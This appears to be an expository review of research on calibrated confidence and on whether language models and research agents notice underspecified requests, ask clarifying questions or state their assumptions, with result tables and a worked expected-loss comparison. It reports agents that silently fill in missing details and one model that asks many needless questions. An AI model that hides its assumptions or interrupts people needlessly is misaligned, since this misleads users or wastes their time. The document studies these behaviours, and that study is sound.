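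Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on trivia questions, often after removing paragraphs it needed to answer them. Training with their reward gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% with their reward and 63.0% with the ordinary one). On six other data sets, the ECE was 0.21 with their reward and 0.46 with the ordinary one.

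This reward doesn't distinguish ignorance from ambiguity. If people who asked about the snake meant each film equally often, the model would learn to name one actor and state 50% confidence, just as it would if it were guessing between two names. If everyone who wrote the training questions meant the 2016 film, it would learn to answer "Johansson" with 100% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated on those questions but wouldn't warn someone who meant the 1967 film.

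In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list three different answers, each with its own probability. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three probabilities. One output for a feverish patient coughing blood gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of each model's first answer.

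| Task | One answer, ordinary reward | One answer, calibration reward | Three answers, ordinary reward | Three answers, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Trivia with missing paragraphs | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

With the calibration reward, listing three answers lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 55% to 43%, but raised the accuracy of the first program from 27% to 48%. On trivia, calibration was worse with three answers than with one, because the model's three probabilities tended to add up to 1. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the model should have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't listed.

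These experiments mostly tested missing facts and questions with several right answers, so they don't show that a model trained this way would list several readings of a request. A list of answers also doesn't explain why there are several. A user who sees "Holloway 0.5, Johansson 0.5" can't tell whether the uncertainty is about the cast or about which film she meant. "Holloway in the 1967 film, Johansson in the 2016 film" answers her question for either film without needing probabilities.

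## Do language models notice underspecified requests and say so?

If a user asks who played a character in *The Jungle Book* without saying which of two films she means, a model has to notice both readings before it can name the actor in each. When someone uses a trained model, her request serves as the objective. If she asks it to "make the report shorter", the model's habits from training determine whether it trims sentences or cuts chapters. Choosing between these readings should be easier than choosing between equally good solutions during training, because the user knows what she wants and can often reply within seconds.

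### Recognising ambiguity without mentioning it

*Knowing but Not Showing* describes a test of ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a data set in which people have marked the ambiguous questions. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because there are several films with different actresses. The sample had 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. The researchers asked each model whether each question was ambiguous. Separately, they had it simply answer the questions, and another model checked the replies for clarifying questions. Results for five of the ten models were:

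| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked the user about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |

Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 86%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it also asked them in response to 5.4% of the clear questions, so a clarifying question from it did not show that the original question was ambiguous.

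The paper's title overstates how well the models could distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for most of the clear questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, judging ambiguous questions to be ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, but they passed almost none of that information on to the user. The count of direct answers also includes replies that cover several readings, such as naming the actress in each film, which many users would prefer to a clarifying question.

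When the researchers supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. The researchers suggest that models treat a passage as a sign that the question is answerable. They also attribute the behavior to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful, though they didn't test this. All ten models are now old, so these rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current assistants.

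### Research agents that answer a different question

A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations, so misreading a request wastes more of the user's time. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what people leave out of their queries. Three junior researchers used one of these agents for two weeks and rewrote any query that gave an unsatisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or place, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

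Models may be especially poor at spotting gaps in scope. In the AmbigQA test, when models correctly called a question ambiguous, they gave missing scope as the reason much less often than people did.

Wen and colleagues then used a language model to remove these three kinds of detail from queries in three test sets, and checked the results by hand. They gave both versions of each query to three agents and scored every answer against the requirements of the complete query. The table shows average scores, out of a maximum of 1, on one test set, ResearchQA.

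| Agent | Complete query | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Making all the changes that applied to a query lowered scores by 60% to 65% on this test set and by 26% to 53% on the other two. Some of this loss was unavoidable. When the researchers replaced "*Duddingtonia flagrans*" with "a fungus" in one query, no agent could have guessed the species, and DR Tulu's score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. In other cases the agent filled the gap easily. Replacing "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" raised one score from 0.59 to 0.84.

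Checking the citations would not have revealed that a query was missing details. With all the details removed, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them went from 50% to 51% for DR Tulu and from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. One query asked about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, the report focused mostly on patients coughing up blood, and its score halved. A doctor could confirm that the sources supported the report and still not learn whether to use the drug after a tonsillectomy.

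The researchers sorted the agents' behaviour into three categories. "Ask" means the agent asked the user for clarification instead of answering. "Assume" means it acknowledged the gap, stated an assumption and went ahead. "Unaware" means it gave no sign of noticing the gap. The table shows the results for queries with all the details removed.

| Agent | Test set | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
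| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification far more often than the models in the AmbigQA test, but in fewer than one case in five. The agents' instructions didn't mention that queries might be incomplete.

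The agents' searches show that they filled in missing details out of habit. When a request lacked details, more of the words in their search queries came from neither the user nor any document they had found. The agents also switched topics more often and narrowed their searches less. Wen and colleagues suggest that a rise in these untraceable words could be used to detect requests that lack information, which would help in the many runs where the agent itself gives no sign that anything is missing.

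In three of the four conditions, runs that stated an assumption lost more points than runs that showed no awareness. Agents may state assumptions mainly when the gap is large, so this doesn't show that stating them did harm. Suppose 100 queries have small gaps that lose 10 points each, and another 100 have large gaps that lose 40. Stating an assumption always reduces the loss by 5 points, and agents do it for 10 of the small gaps and 50 of the large ones. Runs that state an assumption then lose 30 points on average, while the others lose about 21, even though stating an assumption always helps.

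| Runs | Small gaps | Large gaps | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an assumption | 10 runs, losing 5 each | 50 runs, losing 35 each | 30 |
| Showed no awareness | 90 runs, losing 10 each | 50 runs, losing 40 each | about 21 |

Runs with a stated assumption look worse, even though stating one helped every time. Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A fair test would run the same query with and without a stated assumption. It would also have to count a benefit that the scores leave out. A doctor who reads "assuming the bleeding is in the lungs" at the top can stop there and correct the query.

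### Long tasks, and asking too much

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested agents on office work, programming and tasks that use many software tools. They made the tasks incomplete as follows:

1. A language model finds details that someone could remove from a complete task, such as which file to use.
2. It deletes one or two of them.
3. Agents attempt the incomplete task several times. If they always fail, the detail was critical. If they always succeed, they could work it out for themselves. In between, the results vary.
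4. The researchers discard cases where the deletion left a different but complete task. "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", for example, and an agent has no reason to query that.

This produced 285 tasks. Agents attempted them with and without a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, which had the missing details but gave them only when asked. The table counts a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

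| Tasks | Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success without the tool | Success with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Software tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Software tools | Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Software tools | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Programming | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Programming | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
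| Programming | Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| Programming | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

These models asked for clarification far more often than the ones in the AmbigQA test. They were newer, but they also had a tool for asking, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better models.

GPT-5.2 asked too many questions. In 20 of the 100 software-tool tasks, agents could work out the missing detail without asking. Since GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts overall, it must have done so in at least 85% of its attempts on those 20 tasks. A model that reviewed the transcripts found needless questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts that included questions, compared with 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's attempts with questions also had badly worded ones, most often because it packed several questions into one.

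The Gemini models more often asked too little. Gemini 3 Flash never used the tool on the programming tasks, although 31 of the 100 depended on a critical detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rarely asked on these tasks, so the problem isn't limited to one developer's models.

Pu and colleagues compare models by how much each question improved the results. On the software-tool tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose by 0.07 percentage points per question and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.17. This measure favors models that seldom ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure overall, 0.24, on the office tasks, where it asked in only 18% of attempts and its success rate rose by less than 5 points.

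To find out how much additional questions help, the researchers changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions by adding a sentence about the user to its instructions. They then measured the average share of each task it completed over 300 attempts.

| What the instructions said about the user | Questions asked | Gain in share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
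| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

A gain of one point over 300 attempts is equivalent to three tasks. The first 124 questions therefore gained the equivalent of about 50 tasks, or one for every 2.5 questions. The next 62 gained one for every three questions, and the last 80 only one for every 12, which may still be worthwhile if each task would take someone an afternoon. The results also show that a user can make an agent ask more or less by telling it how busy she is.

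In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, replacing a detail in a request with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could cause more trouble than deleting it. The agent often assumed it knew which file the user meant, while a deleted detail could be easier to notice.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found that asking helps in programming. It removed information from a standard set of software problems and tested separately whether models notice the gap, ask a useful question and use the reply. Interaction improved performance by up to 74% compared with working alone.

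### Rewarding useful questions

Telling a model to ask when necessary doesn't reliably work. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried this with a small model on questions about company accounts. When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Training it to imitate example conversations made its answers more accurate, but it then never asked for clarification.

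Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first is for a correct final answer. The second, *counterfactual information gain*, is for how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without it)

Suppose someone asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the accounts list figures for 2018 and 2019. If the model asks which year, the user's reply might raise the probability of the correct figure from 0.4 to 0.8, a gain of log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. A fixed copy of the model supplies both probabilities. If the model asks for "more context", the user may just repeat the question, and the gain is close to 0. Training multiplies the gain by 0.3 and adds it to the other rewards.

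The third reward depends on whether people had labelled the question ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

These numbers reflect a judgement about how bad it is to interrupt people. Failing to ask for clarification of an ambiguous question lowers the reward by 0.6 compared with asking, and asking needlessly lowers it by 0.3 compared with not asking. Based on this reward alone, the model should ask whenever its estimated chance of ambiguity is above one in three.

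After training, a 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 out of 1, up from 0.581 after imitation alone. When trained without the third reward, it asked for clarification on only 17% of the ambiguous questions. When trained without the information gain, it still did so on 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

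Because most questions are clear, asking about 26% of the clear ones would make about 61% of the model's interruptions needless. About 16% of the questions in this data set are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones.

On other questions, the model may ask for clarification too rarely. It did so for 9.4% of the questions in NQ Open, a set it hadn't trained on. Li and colleagues count this low rate as a success, but it is a good sign only if most of the questions are clear. *Knowing but Not Showing* cites earlier work that found that over half the questions in NQ Open's source collection are underspecified.

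The answer to a clarifying question may also be informative without changing what the agent does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about her but wouldn't help the agent choose, so it would be more useful to ask when she has to arrive.

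CLEAT therefore values a question by its effect on the result. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the agent finishes the task several times after asking the question and several times without being made to ask it. The question's value is the difference between the two average scores. If the agent books a suitable trip 80% of the time after asking about the budget and 60% of the time otherwise, the question's value is 0.2. If the agent later learns to find the budget in the user's calendar and succeeds 80% of the time either way, the value falls to zero, so CLEAT keeps measuring throughout training. A small separate model learns to predict these values. The finished system asks the available question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, the agent continues without this guidance and may still choose to ask a question.

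Huang and colleagues compared CLEAT with 13 other methods in ten settings, using a 4-billion-parameter model. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten. On travel planning, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method and 26.7% for the untrained model. Some other leads were too small to mean much, such as 24.9% to 24.2% on telecom support. On IN3, CLEAT judged correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. A model that always asked might have done better, since asking was the right choice for 88% of the IN3 queries in the CLAIM test.

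Even after this training, the agent resolved every missing point in only about 35% of cases on a set of requests that lacked information. The method also needs to replay the same conversation many times with the same hidden goal, which is easy with a simulated user but nearly impossible with a real one.

### A test with real users

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant with simulated users, who answer patiently and never misunderstand their own goals, and then tried it on people. The assistant had to write a description that another model would use to generate an image. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewarded the assistant for the share of hidden details that its final description included. During training, the assistant could ask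 at most one question per hidden detail.

With a patient simulated user, the untrained model recovered 28% of the hidden details and the trained one 78%. When neither could ask questions, the untrained model recovered 15% and the trained one 14%. The trained model was no better at guessing, so the improvement came from better questions.

When the assistant could decide when to stop asking questions, it usually asked fewer, and the share of details it recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The researchers also trained a version with impatient simulated users, expecting that it might learn to ask its most valuable questions first. It did slightly worse with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones.

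In the preregistered study, 76 people took part in 456 sessions. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 of an assistant's questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, their images matched the photographs significantly better than with the untrained one, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time. This is the best evidence here that training on simulated users can help an assistant choose what to ask real ones. However, the assistant asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped it, so the study didn't test whether it could tell when to ask. The participants could also see the image they wanted, while someone who wants a shorter report may not know exactly what she wants until she sees a draft.

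### Asking, guessing and stating an assumption

Interrupting the user with a question takes her attention, may delay the work until she replies, and can make her trust the assistant less if it happens often. A wrong guess can waste the whole task. The assistant can sometimes avoid both problems by going ahead with the more likely interpretation, keeping the original, and saying what it assumed.

Suppose, as with the tank classifier's question, that there is a 0.7 chance that "make the report shorter" means trimming sentences, that asking carries a loss of 5, and that a wrong guess the user doesn't notice carries a loss of 100. If she does notice, redoing the work carries a loss of 10. Suppose also that she will notice only if she reads a note from the assistant.

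| What the assistant does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Trims sentences and leaves no note | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Asks first | 5 |
| Trims and leaves a note, which she always reads | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Trims and leaves a note, which she misses one time in five | 0.3 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) = 8.4 |

With these numbers, leaving a note is better than asking only if she misses the note less than about 7% of the time. A note at the top of a one-page summary would probably meet that threshold, but one in the middle of a 30-page research report probably wouldn't.

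The work also has to be easy to redo. If redoing it meant a loss of 20 instead of 10, the expected loss would be 6 even if she always read the note, so the assistant should ask. This favours asking before a long research task, because the user may otherwise discover the mistake only after reading the whole report, and then have to wait for another. It also favours asking before sending an email or deleting files, since a note afterwards doesn't undo either. For a short factual question, the assistant can usually answer under each reading instead of asking.

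An agent on a long task can also ask its question and keep working on the parts that don't depend on the answer. If it has to guess, it should report both its choice and the alternative. For example, after being asked to shorten a report, it could write, "I trimmed sentences and kept every chapter, but I can cut chapters instead." The user then knows she can ask for the other version, which she wouldn't learn from "I shortened the report."
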